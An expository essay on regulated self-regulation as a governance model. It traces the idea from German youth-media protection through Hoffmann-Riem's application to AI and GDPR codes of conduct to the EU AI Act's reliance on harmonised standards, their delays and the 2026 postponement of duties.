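# Regulated self-regulation (regulierte Selbstregulierung) as a model for governing AI

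## What regulated self-regulation is and how it works

Regulated self-regulation (*regulierte Selbstregulierung*) is a way of governing an industry. Private actors make or apply rules with relative autonomy, while the state uses law to make those rules serve public purposes too. The concept developed in German public law in the 1990s, and its early uses included broadcasting, telecommunications and environmental protection. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, the scholar most closely associated with it, has since applied it to algorithmic systems, and parts of the EU's AI Act resemble it.

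In *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens*, the Hamburg media lawyers Schulz and Held (2002) define regulated self-regulation as self-regulation that fits into a framework set by the state or rests on a legal basis. It combines command regulation with pure self-regulation. Under command regulation, the state sets rules for firms and officials check that they obey. Under pure self-regulation, the state stays out because it expects the industry, or simply the market, to reach the goal unaided. An industry code of conduct with no law behind it is a typical case. Schulz and Held keep their definition deliberately wide, so that it covers both an association that writes and polices its own rules and one that only polices rules the state has written.

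"Co-regulation" is the nearest English equivalent of *regulierte Selbstregulierung*, and many authors treat the two terms as synonyms. Schulz and Held avoided the English term because some writers use it only for cooperation between an authority and an industry body. The regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite popularized "enforced self-regulation", a narrower model in which each firm writes its own rules and the regulator approves them and punishes breaches. "Meta-regulation" usually refers to the state's supervision of firms' internal control systems.

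### The guarantor state

The idea belongs to a wider change in how German lawyers described the state. For much of the twentieth century, public authorities planned, and often supplied, essential services themselves. A guarantor state (*Gewährleistungsstaat*) leaves the task to others but remains responsible for ensuring that it is done adequately. In telecommunications, for example, a 1994 constitutional amendment gave the business to private companies and left the federation with a duty to ensure adequate service across the country. Such a state needs a way to steer people who do not work for it.

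Commands seemed poorly suited to this. Schulz and Held describe a legislature less and less able to reach its political aims through its own rules, with side effects, such as burdens on firms, that could cancel out the gains. To write detailed rules for a fast-moving industry, an authority needs information that firms hold, and by the time it has gathered that information the industry may have moved on. Firms also resist detailed orders, or comply with the letter and look for ways around them, and they may be more willing to follow rules that their own association wrote. The constitution also protects occupational freedom and property, and in the media freedom of expression as well, so the state has to justify each intrusion, and a scheme that leaves the first decision to private parties intrudes less.

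Schulz and Held contrast the German debate with the Anglo-American idea of "regulation", which they see as concerned with balancing private interests. The German version also pursues objective goals, some of them constitutional. The industry's agreement does not remove those goals, so regulated self-regulation is not a programme of deregulation.

Schulz and Held credit Hoffmann-Riem with bringing the term into German legal scholarship. He was a professor in Hamburg and sat on the Federal Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2008. A symposium for his sixtieth birthday led to the volume *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Steuerungskonzept des Gewährleistungsstaates* (2001), whose contributors applied the concept to subjects ranging from media law to the law of police and public assembly. The volume includes a short essay by Andreas Voßkuhle on the term's history as a "key concept".

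In the same volume, Dieter Grimm, a former constitutional judge, looked for forerunners in the history of the constitutional state and had trouble finding any. Legal historians have since found more, partly because they use the term more loosely. Collin and Duve (2015), in *Regulated self-regulation from a legal historical perspective*, apply it to any social self-organisation that also serves public purposes within a state framework. By that definition, the practice is much older than the theory. *Regulated Self-Regulation from a Legal Historical Perspective*, a collection of legal sources from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, documents it in several fields in Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

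### The working sequence

Schemes differ in detail, but a complete one runs through six steps.

1. The legislature sets a goal in law, usually in general terms.
2. A private body, often an industry association, turns the goal into workable rules or decides individual cases under it.
3. A public authority checks the rules, or the body behind them, and grants recognition if they meet conditions fixed by law.
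4. Firms that follow the recognised rules receive a legal benefit, for example protection from official action.
5. Someone monitors whether firms keep to the rules, and whether the private body does its job.
6. If private rule-making fails, a public authority steps in with its own rules, orders or fines. This power is the backstop.

The fourth and sixth steps depend on each other, because protection from the regulator matters little to a firm that has no reason to fear the regulator.

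Voluntary schemes without these legal supports have a mixed record in Germany. Petra Buck-Heeb, a law professor in Hannover, looked for success stories to open a lecture but found failures, as she recounts in *Self-regulation in Private Law in Japan and Germany* (2018), edited by Baum, Bälz and Dernauer. The banks' central committee had promised every citizen a payment account, but most of its member institutions did not provide one. Since June 2016 a statute has given every consumer the right to an account, though it also implemented an EU directive, so the broken promise was not the only cause. A 2010 provision of the corporate governance code and an industry pledge in 2011 did little to raise the number of women on supervisory boards, and parliament then imposed a 30 per cent quota on listed companies. Self-regulation of executive pay also fell short, and legislation followed. In these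 cases the only backstop was new legislation, which is slow. The government's quota bill came five years after the code provision. Under regulated self-regulation, an authority already has the power to step in when a scheme fails.

### An example: protecting minors in the media

Germany's sixteen states wrote regulated self-regulation into the *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* (2002), a treaty on protecting minors in broadcasting and online media. It took effect in April 2003, and the states have amended it since.

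The treaty states the goal as a duty on providers. Anyone who distributes content likely to impair the development of children or adolescents must ensure that the age groups concerned do not normally encounter it. Providers can choose whether to put up a technical barrier, attach an age label that filter software can read, or restrict the content to late hours. Content unsuitable for under-16s, for example, may run between 10 pm and 6 am. The treaty also bans some material outright in § 4(1), including incitement to hatred and child pornography.

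The treaty allows private self-monitoring bodies to judge questions such as whether a given film would impair a twelve-year-old. When the scheme began, the two main bodies were the FSF for television and the FSM for online services. Each body's examiners work from its own guidelines. But a body's decisions carry legal weight only once it is recognised by the KJM, the joint commission through which the states' media authorities supervise youth protection. To be recognised, a body must have independent, expert examiners, including people from social groups with a particular concern for the young. It also needs funding from many providers, guidelines that can protect minors effectively, a complaints office, and a procedure that gives providers a hearing and allows for review.

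A body that meets the conditions has a right to recognition, according to the states' official explanatory memorandum, the *Amtliche Begründung zum Staatsvertrag über den Schutz der Menschenwürde und den Jugendschutz*. Recognition was not always quick, however. The FSF was recognized by August 2003, but the FSM, which applied in January 2004, went to court over the conditions attached to recognition and did not settle with the KJM until October 2005.

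Suppose a broadcaster wants to show a film rated 16 at 9 pm, an hour earlier than usual. It submits the film to the FSF, whose examiners approve the slot, perhaps with conditions, and the broadcaster complies. The KJM may think 9 pm is too early, but under § 20(3) of the *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag* it can proceed against the broadcaster only if the FSF exceeded the legal limits of its margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), the room for judgement that the law leaves it. The *Amtliche Begründung* names misreading a legal term and getting the facts wrong as two typical ways of exceeding those limits.

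Because online content is usually public before anyone examines it, the KJM must first refer an alleged breach to the body to which the provider belongs. It may overrule that body's decision, or its failure to decide, only on the same narrow ground. This protection does not cover a broadcaster that never submitted its film or ignored the FSF's conditions, or anyone who distributes material that § 4(1) bans outright.

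Monitoring under the treaty relies on complaints and on jugendschutz.net, an office of the states that checks online content. When jugendschutz.net suspects that a member of a recognised body has broken the rules, it alerts that body first. The body has one week to open proceedings, and if it does nothing, the KJM is informed. As a backstop, the KJM can prohibit content or impose fines through the state media authorities, and it can withdraw a body's recognition.

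### What the official evaluation found

The states knew they were entering new territory and agreed at the outset to have the scheme reviewed. The federal and state governments commissioned the resulting study, the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Analyse des Jugendmedienschutzsystems* (2007). The researchers first asked whether the rules and organisations were suited to their purpose, then how they worked in practice. They drew on case law, annual reports and statistics, interviewed experts and held a workshop with the parties involved. Two of the evaluators, Wolfgang Schulz, who led the project, and Thorsten Held, had proposed ways of using the concept in 2002. Their earlier work is a reason to treat the favourable findings with some caution and to give the critical ones more weight.

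The concept started slowly, but practically everyone involved had come to approve of it. The evaluators used the term "shield effect" for the protection that a recognised body's decision gives a provider against the regulator. This protection nearly always held. By 2007 the KJM had found only two cases in which the FSF exceeded its margin, one concerning three episodes of a cosmetic-surgery show and the other a feature film. It had found none for the FSM, but this is weak evidence because the KJM had referred only one breach by a full FSM member to that body.

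Incentives to join varied. Moving a film from 8:15 pm to after 10 pm could cost a channel several million euros in advertising, which gave it a reason not to submit the film. Most large broadcasters still belonged to the FSF. Online, the FSM attracted mainly companies that wanted a family-friendly image and adult-content providers that wanted to stand out from less careful rivals. Others saw little point in joining because they thought the regulator was unlikely to catch them.

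The most serious weakness was the supervision of the private bodies themselves. The Hans-Bredow-Institut concluded that the treaty did not spell out this supervision sufficiently and that nobody carried it out systematically. The KJM apparently did not re-examine samples of the bodies' decisions to check whether their general approach was sound. Its only sanction against a body was to revoke recognition, which the institute thought was so drastic that it would probably never happen. The institute proposed milder sanctions, such as formal objections and fines. The states have since partly addressed the weakness. Under the current *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*, the KJM can demand that a body annul a decision that exceeded its margin or carry out neglected duties. It can also withdraw recognition in part or attach conditions to it.

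The scheme's effect on children is harder to judge. The same reform that strengthened the private bodies also created the KJM, and the evaluation had no comparison group, so it could not separate their effects. The researchers warned that a study of this kind does not support general predictions about a regulatory model.

### The objection from democratic legitimacy

The main legal objection is that private bodies without a democratic mandate decide matters that belong to parliament. German constitutional case law requires parliament to settle the essential questions itself, above all where fundamental rights are at stake. Voters don't choose the FSF's examiners, directly or indirectly, yet the examiners' rulings affect broadcasters' freedom, what adults can watch at 9 pm, and the protection of minors, which the constitution obliges the state to secure. Broadcasters chose to join the FSF,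 but parents and viewers had no such choice.

Defenders reply that the statute fixes the essentials and that the state stays answerable. In the youth-media case, the legislature itself set the duty, the age groups, the outright bans and the conditions for recognition. Buck-Heeb reports in Baum and colleagues that, on the prevailing German view, only the state can make law in the strict sense, so a private rule is binding only where a statute makes it so. Schulz and Held add that the legislature cannot delegate everything, and that how much it can leave to self-regulation without a statutory framework depends on how deeply the matter affects fundamental rights. They rule out delegation, for example, for broadcasts that the state must ban to protect human dignity. The youth-media treaty stays within this limit, since the shield does not cover the material in § 4(1).

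The reply is sound only if the statute has real content and the supervisor actually supervises. The phrase "likely to impair development" is vague, and the private guidelines supply much of its meaning. The KJM cannot correct a decision merely for being wrong, so supervision depends on reviewing each body's overall practice, which nobody did systematically in 2007. Tighter official rules would answer the objection more fully, but they would leave the bodies less room to develop their own standards, which gives firms less reason to take part. The Hans-Bredow-Institut criticised the media authorities' detailed guidelines for narrowing that room.

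## How Hoffmann-Riem applies the concept to algorithms and AI

Hoffmann-Riem applied the concept to the internet before he applied it to AI. He wrote about the internet in a 2016 German essay, which he updated for a Portuguese translation, *Autorregulação, autorregulamentação e autorregulamentação regulamentada no contexto digital* (2019). He turned to AI in *Inteligência Artificial Como Oportunidade para a Regulação Jurídica* (2019), also translated from German, and in "Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Law and Regulation", the opening chapter of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), edited by Wischmeyer and Rademacher. His 2022 German book on law and digitalisation adds examples and classifies a few of the earlier ones differently.

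Hoffmann-Riem starts from the idea of the guarantor state, which is responsible for safeguarding individual rights and the common good. Large technology firms run much of digital life under rules that they write and enforce themselves, and those rules bind users who had no say in them. He argues that the state has to set limits, monitor developments and correct them when they go wrong. He finds support in a 2008 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court, which recognised a fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems. On his reading, the state must also protect such systems against private parties. Individual lawsuits can't provide this protection alone, because users have almost no influence on how a system is built and often don't notice the danger.

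### Why AI is hard to regulate

AI is hard to regulate partly because its effects are so varied. Hoffmann-Riem distinguishes between what a system directly produces, its effects on the people concerned, and its long-term effects on society. Airbnb, for example, arranges short stays, but it also changes how many homes are available for long-term rent. A law on AI in general would miss much of this, so he expects that particular fields, such as medicine or road traffic, will need additional rules.

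Lawmakers also have to act without knowing how the technology will develop. Their rules must leave room for useful inventions but be strict enough to prevent harm. Systems that keep learning make this harder, because they may drift unnoticed towards results that nobody wants or can undo. Hoffmann-Riem therefore wants the law to include ways to reverse course.

Opacity is another problem. Several firms may contribute parts to one system without fully understanding each other's work, and after a system has learned from data, even its programmers may not know how it operates. The law sometimes adds to the problem, as when Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the credit agency Schufa's scoring method as a trade secret.

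The last group of obstacles concerns power. Hoffmann-Riem explains that a few firms came to dominate because digital services cost a lot to develop and very little to copy, and because many become more useful as more people join. Such firms can choose where to locate a business and, within limits, which country's law governs their contracts. Competition law helps only partly, because it is mainly designed to keep markets working, not to deal with manipulation or discrimination in general. There is also no worldwide competition law.

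Some of these obstacles favor regulated self-regulation, and others count against it. If firms hold the knowledge, the state has good reason to let them draft the rules, but it has equally good reason not to rely on those drafts if the same firms are powerful and skilled at avoiding the law. Much depends on how strictly the law binds them, and Hoffmann-Riem's typology is largely an attempt to sort arrangements by the state's role.

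### The types of rules

Self-structuring (*Selbstgestaltung*) is at one end of the range, where people or firms pursue their own goals, as when a company designs a recommendation algorithm and builds a business on it. Self-imposed rules (*Selbstregelung*) are close to this. Google's 2018 AI principles, for example, state how the company intends to behave, but users can't enforce them in court.

Societal self-regulation begins when people who did not write a rule also follow it. One example in the 2022 book is the Robots Exclusion Protocol, a convention for marking which pages of a website automated crawlers should not visit. Experts devised it without the state, and companies including Google and Facebook adopted it. Hoffmann-Riem had earlier also required the rules to be binding, as an association's rules are on its members. Even then, he included technical standards that had become binding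 in practice because the whole market used them.

In hybrid regulation, which Hoffmann-Riem also calls co-regulation, public bodies help to develop private rules or to decide what weight they carry. His example is IT security in critical infrastructure such as energy and water supply. German law requires the operators to protect their systems. They or their associations may propose security standards for their industry, and the Federal Office for Information Security examines whether those standards meet the legal duty.

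In the 2022 book, Hoffmann-Riem separately discusses commitments that firms offer to avoid sanctions. After a competition authority opens a case against an internet company, the company promises to change its practices or make a payment, and the authority closes the case. The authority avoids a difficult search for proof and possibly years in court, while the company helps write its own obligations and probably pays less than it would have in fines. Hoffmann-Riem warns that a firm that expects to settle may push its market power as far as it can, since the worst likely outcome is another promise. He gives no figures on how often this happens, but his argument about incentives applies to any scheme in which the authority habitually stops short of using its full powers.

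Hoffmann-Riem uses regulated self-regulation to cover a wide range of state influence on private rule-making, including binding requirements, incentives and the creation of new bodies. In 2022 he even included competition law, arguing that it keeps the market working and that the market is itself a self-regulating structure. A concept this broad, covering both an approved industry code and the general law against cartels, gives little guidance to anyone designing a scheme for AI.

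The remaining two types on the 2019 list are direct state regulation and techno-regulation. Direct state regulation, such as a ban on discrimination, binds firms without any private rule in between. In techno-regulation, software itself applies or enforces a norm.

### Codes of conduct in data protection

Hoffmann-Riem's most detailed example comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Articles 40 to 42 encourage associations to write codes of conduct that spell out the regulation's general duties for their industry. He notes that these codes can cover AI when it processes personal data.

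An association of firms that sell recruitment software might want common rules for disguising applicants' identities before their records are used to train a model. It can choose to draft a code and submit it to a data protection authority. The authority gives an opinion on whether the code complies with the GDPR and approves it if it contains sufficient safeguards. If the code covers only one country, the authority then enters it in a public register. If it concerns several member states, the authority must consult the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, before approving it. The Commission may then declare such a code generally valid throughout the EU.

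A private body with the necessary expertise can monitor the firms that sign up if the authority has accredited it. The body must act against a firm that breaks the code and can suspend or exclude that firm. The authority keeps all its powers and can withdraw the accreditation. Article 42 adds voluntary certificates and seals, which also leave a firm's legal responsibility unchanged.

Data protection codes are weakest at the fourth of the six steps of a complete scheme, the legal benefit. A firm can cite its membership of an approved code as one element in showing that it complies, and an authority must take membership into account when it decides on a fine. But the authority can still investigate the firm and reach its own view of the same conduct. The codes offer no shield comparable to the one in German youth protection, and their members also pay for monitoring.

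This may be one reason why cross-border codes came slowly. Authorities approved the first two, both for cloud services, in May and June 2021, three years after the GDPR began to apply. The Belgian authority approved the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, and the French authority approved a code from CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure providers. The French authority approved another in September 2024, for companies that carry out clinical research under contract. Some national authorities have also approved codes for their own countries, including a Spanish code on advertising that lets people settle complaints out of court.

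The EU Cloud Code is a working example of such a scheme. Providers sign up particular services, not their whole business. SCOPE Europe, the accredited monitoring body, checks each service against the code before listing it publicly, and rechecks it regularly. Customers can use the list to choose a supplier, which gives providers a commercial reason to join even though the legal benefit is modest. That incentive works best where customers are businesses with their own data protection duties. A job applicant whose records end up in a training set can't reward a careful supplier, because the applicant doesn't choose the software.

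### Where the typology blurs

Hoffmann-Riem classifies the official vetting of security standards as hybrid regulation and the official approval of data protection codes as regulated self-regulation, although the two procedures look much the same.

| | Security standards for critical infrastructure | Data protection codes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty behind the rules | Operators must protect their IT systems | Firms must process personal data lawfully |
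| Who drafts | Operators or their associations | Associations and similar bodies |
| Is drafting voluntary? | Yes | Yes |
| Who examines the draft | Federal Office for Information Security | Data protection authority |
| Result of a successful examination | A finding that the standard is suitable | Approval of the code |
| His category | Hybrid regulation | Regulated self-regulation |

His definitions don't explain the difference. An authority that approves a data protection code helps decide how much weight a private rule carries, which makes the arrangement hybrid. Testing an industry's security standard against a statutory duty is regulated self-regulation because the office that does it makes private rules serve a public purpose. Hoffmann-Riem partly concedes this when he remarks that the term "hybrid regulation" also fits several of his examples of regulated self-regulation.

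Some of Hoffmann-Riem's other classifications have changed or fit poorly. The same office publishes catalogues of basic IT security measures, which companies may use to obtain a certificate. He called these catalogues hybrid in 2019 and regulated self-regulation in 2022. Neither label fits well, because a public authority writes the catalogues and companies only decide whether to use them. The 2022 book also places the German press code under societal self-regulation, in which the state has no part. Yet if an online news site accepts the code and the Press Council's complaints procedure, the state media authority cannot sanction it for breaches of journalistic standards. This protection makes the arrangement close to the youth-protection model.

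The overlap between the two terms is less of a problem if "hybrid" describes who takes part in making a rule or putting it into effect, and "regulated self-regulation" describes what the state is trying to achieve and how much it leaves to private actors. One scheme can then be both, and agreeing on a label doesn't establish whether the scheme is good. It is more useful to ask who can reject a bad draft, what a firm gains by following the rules, and what happens if it breaks them.

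### When firms decide about other people's rights

In some of his examples, private companies have power over people outside the industry. In the Google Spain judgment of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove links from search results for a person's name when, for instance, the information was outdated. Hoffmann-Riem treats this as a court regulating self-regulation, since Google decides on removal requests and set up an expert council to advise it on how to do so. He also calls it a clear weakness of the judgment that a dominant commercial firm decides what the public can easily find.

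Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 dealt with a similar conflict, between free expression online and the rights of people defamed or threatened by posts. Large social networks had to remove manifestly illegal posts, generally within 24 hours of a complaint. They could refer harder cases to a recognised body, which the statute called an "institution of regulated self-regulation", if they agreed to accept its decision. The FSM, already active in youth protection, gained this recognition in 2020. Fines of up to €50 million backed the scheme. The EU's Digital Services Act has since displaced most of the statute.

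Courts can also regulate how a firm applies its own rules. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice accepted that Facebook may ban hate speech that the law allows, but attached conditions. Facebook must tell users that it has removed a post and warn them before it blocks an account. In both cases it must give reasons, let the user respond and then decide again. Users gain some of the protection they would have against a public authority, but Facebook keeps its power to make the rules, and the procedure gives users no say in them.

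### His doubts about private power

In his 2022 book, Hoffmann-Riem concludes that regulated self-regulation has so far failed to break the power of the global technology firms, or even to secure a fair balance of interests throughout the digital economy. He doubts that the firms' own rules aim for anything near the level of protection that the rule of law would demand.

Hoffmann-Riem relies here on the sociologist Ulrich Dolata and the legal scholar Heike Schweitzer, who describe platforms as rule-makers for the markets they run. Schweitzer calls them "private legislators". eBay's terms set out how buyers and sellers on its site conclude a contract, and Airbnb's set out how hosts and guests may cancel. Platforms also build many rules into their design, such as rating and payment systems, without writing them down as terms. Unlike laws, which parliament debates in public before passing them,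 a platform's rules are usually already in force when users first encounter them, and users can only accept them or leave. Schweitzer concludes that the state must set standards for this private law-making where people have no real alternative to a platform.

This is a serious objection from the scholar who did most to establish the concept. The youth-protection scheme could work with broadcasters that needed a German licence and had a great deal to lose. A global platform may have more money and technical knowledge than its supervisor, and an industry association adds little when one company can set the rules for a whole market. But his verdict rests on legal analysis and other scholars' descriptions, and he did not compare markets under stronger and weaker rules. He also reached it before the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act applied, which both allow the Commission to fine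 the largest platforms a percentage of their worldwide turnover. The failures he describes could therefore result from weak enforcement powers as much as from the model itself.

Hoffmann-Riem concludes that private rules need stronger legal backing. He expects most technology companies to prefer ethical principles to legal duties, because vague principles leave them free to pursue their own interests. He accepts that ethics can guide the law, but insists on rules that carry sanctions and for which the state is at least jointly responsible.

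For AI, Hoffmann-Riem sees accredited private bodies that audit and certify systems as candidates for regulated self-regulation. Certification could be voluntary, with lighter liability as the reward, and compulsory in risky fields. He would add continuous monitoring, and would rather have a specialised digital agency, perhaps for the whole EU, than extend the work of the data protection authorities. He also suggests "innovation forcing", in which the law sets a standard that nobody can yet meet but that seems achievable, and a deadline for meeting it. If developers miss the deadline and the legislature doesn't extend it, they have to give up that type of AI, which would be a far stronger backstop than anything in the data protection codes.

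### His view of the 2021 draft of the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, shortly before Hoffmann-Riem finished his 2022 book. The draft banned a few practices, imposed detailed duties on high-risk systems, required disclosure of what some other systems are, and left the rest alone. Hoffmann-Riem welcomed the attempt to leave room for innovation. He observed that the Commission wanted to support self-regulation, or at least not block it, most visibly through voluntary codes for systems outside the high-risk group.

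He offered only first comments and left detailed criticism to others, some of whom thought the draft too considerate of business. His main reservation concerned the draft's borrowing from established fields of law, including product liability law, which developed around physical goods. He accepted this in principle, as long as the borrowed rules could cope with software and new forms of AI. He also warned that rapid technical progress might soon make the draft inadequate. This happened before it became law, and the version the EU adopted in 2024 added separate duties for general-purpose AI models to the Commission's draft.

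Hoffmann-Riem also noted that the draft had no special rules for risky research, meaning work on AI that might lead to unforeseen and possibly irreversible developments. In 2019 he had described well-known books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark on the dangers of advanced AI as probably too alarmist in tone. Still, he pointed out that the draft would reach research only indirectly, through its rules on marketing and using AI systems and through supervised test environments. The final Act keeps that approach and makes it explicit. It exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research. In general, it also does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, although this second exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions.

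## Technical standards for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act regulates high-risk systems largely by the method the EU has used for product safety since 1985. Under this "New Approach", the legislature sets only the essential requirements for a product, such as a toy, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. A manufacturer that follows the standard can expect the authorities to accept that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. This method is harder to apply to AI than to toys because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

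### From legal requirement to standard

An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act because of its use or because it is a safety component of a product. Annex III lists the uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and remote biometric identification. The product must be one that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do.

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set the requirements. A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market under its own name, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. It must also supply instructions, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Much of the wording is similarly open. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on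 AI* (2026), for example, the provider must judge the remaining risk "acceptable" and use training data that is "sufficiently representative". Engineers can't test a product against such phrases until someone makes them more precise.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to draft the standards for high-risk AI systems. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021. National bodies appoint its experts, who draft by consensus, and then invite public comments and vote on the drafts. According to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but they don't draft. The Commission checks each finished standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official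 Journal.

Under Article 40, this citation creates the presumption of conformity. If a provider followed the standard, an authority that thinks the system falls short has to show why. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement.

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that departs from the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. Systems that meet these specifications are presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, as they would be under a harmonised standard. The Commission may use this power only if it has cited no suitable standard in the Official Journal and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

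*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main standards in JTC 21's programme. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12–14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
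| Dataset quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 |

### Who checks the system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and education, Article 43 leaves this check to the provider alone.

The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may assess their own systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications. They may instead choose to hire a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. They must use one if no standard exists or if they apply only part of one. Biometrics companies therefore have another reason to want standards, which let them avoid an outside examination.

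AI in regulated products is assessed under the procedure in the product's own legislation. Some of that legislation lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessor. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, confirms that they can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI.

Critics of self-assessment point out that a company has an interest in passing its own system. Defenders answer that EU law has long accepted manufacturers' own declarations for many goods, including toys. National market surveillance authorities can also demand the documentation, order corrections or a withdrawal, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But these powers are mostly used after the sale, when someone has noticed a problem. The defence is therefore weaker for recruitment software than for toys, because a buyer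 can see that a toy has broken, while a rejected job applicant seldom learns how the software ranked anyone else.

### An example: screening job applications

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Under Article 10, a company that sells employers a tool for ranking applicants by their CVs must examine the tool's training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take "appropriate measures" against them. Under Article 9, it must test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Under Article 14, the company must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand the ranking, avoid trusting it automatically, and override it.

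None of these articles defines an unbiased ranking. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women meet the employer's criteria, a tool that makes no mistakes shortlists those 80 people. It treats qualified men and women alike, yet it selects 50 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. To equalise those rates, it would have to reject qualified men or shortlist unqualified women. A standard on bias could prescribe one measure of bias, require several, or require the provider to choose and give reasons. JTC 21's draft on the subject was still confidential in early 2026.

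The quality management standard covers the company's procedures, not the ranking. Article 17 requires written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting, and the standard sets out how to organise them into a system that staff can follow and auditors can inspect.

The company then compiles its technical documentation, which covers the tool's purpose, design, data, tests and oversight measures. A small company may use a simplified form. Where appropriate, the instructions for employers must also state how well the tool performs for particular groups. The company's own staff carry out the conformity assessment, and no public official has to examine the tool before employers start using it. The company signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

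If an authority finds that a company's AI tool ranks women lower, but the company had followed a bias standard cited in the Official Journal, the authority must still show that the tool breaches Article 10 of the AI Act. If no such standard has been cited, the company has to defend its choice of measure on its own.

### Late standards and the 2026 postponement

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the AI Act's harmonised standards, April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Official Journal cited the first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The other standards were still in development at that point.

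Even for this first standard, the presumption of conformity is open to dispute. Article 40(1) attaches it to the requirements for systems in Articles 8 to 15, but quality management falls under Article 17. The amended Article 40(2) mentions a presumption for both, so the omission in Article 40(1) is probably a drafting error.

Several things slowed the work. The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, a year before the Act was final, and had to replace it in June 2025. It also found that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI that might have saved work on quality management, differed from the Act in its idea of risk and its overall aim. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

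To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the public enquiry stage, without the usual second, formal vote. They aim to publish them in late 2026. The national bodies therefore lose their vote on the version produced after the enquiry comments.

Parliament and the Council, meanwhile, postponed the deadlines for companies. The amending act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. Those duties, which cover the CV tool, now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the act are late standards and late preparation by the member states, which had to set up authorities and assessment arrangements. The original dates might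 therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been ready on time.

The episode still exposes a weakness in relying on private bodies to write standards. By September 2025 the missed deadline had met one condition for the Commission's backstop, common specifications, yet in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any. It valued the standards bodies' knowledge of the state of the art and was considering guidance to fill the gap. It could also argue that standards were still on their way, and its own officials would have faced the same technical problems. But the private bodies' delay postponed the public duty, so the maker of the CV tool has no obligation under Article 10 to look for bias until December 2027, although data protection and anti-discrimination law continue to apply.

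The duties never legally depended on the standards, because a provider may prove compliance in other ways, but the legislature was unwilling to enforce the duties without standards. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have made the link explicit. The duties would have started once the Commission had decided that standards or other aids were available, and by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Companies with experts on the committee would then have gained time by working slowly. Fixed dates remove most of that incentive, but the legislature has postponed the duties once and may do so again.

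In October 2026 the Commission also proposed a new regulation on standardisation in general. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the proposal aims to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more of a say.

### Value choices in technical form

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that under the Commission's first draft, the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, among bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. The CV example supports their argument, because whoever chooses between equal selection rates and equal treatment of qualified applicants decides what fairness in hiring means. The general objection about democratic legitimacy therefore applies here too.

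Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. Drafters can perhaps do both for accuracy or logging, but it is hard to write a precise test for bias without interpreting the ban on discrimination.

In reply, the Commission points to its own review and to the right of member states and the European Parliament to object formally to a standard. These controls are real but limited. A formal objection can be made only after a standard has been cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission also may not interfere with technical content during drafting as long as the text meets the legal requirements. It can reject a standard that handles fairness poorly, but to set better requirements itself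 it would have to use common specifications, which it has so far not done.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that big technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public can't see who its members represent. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025.

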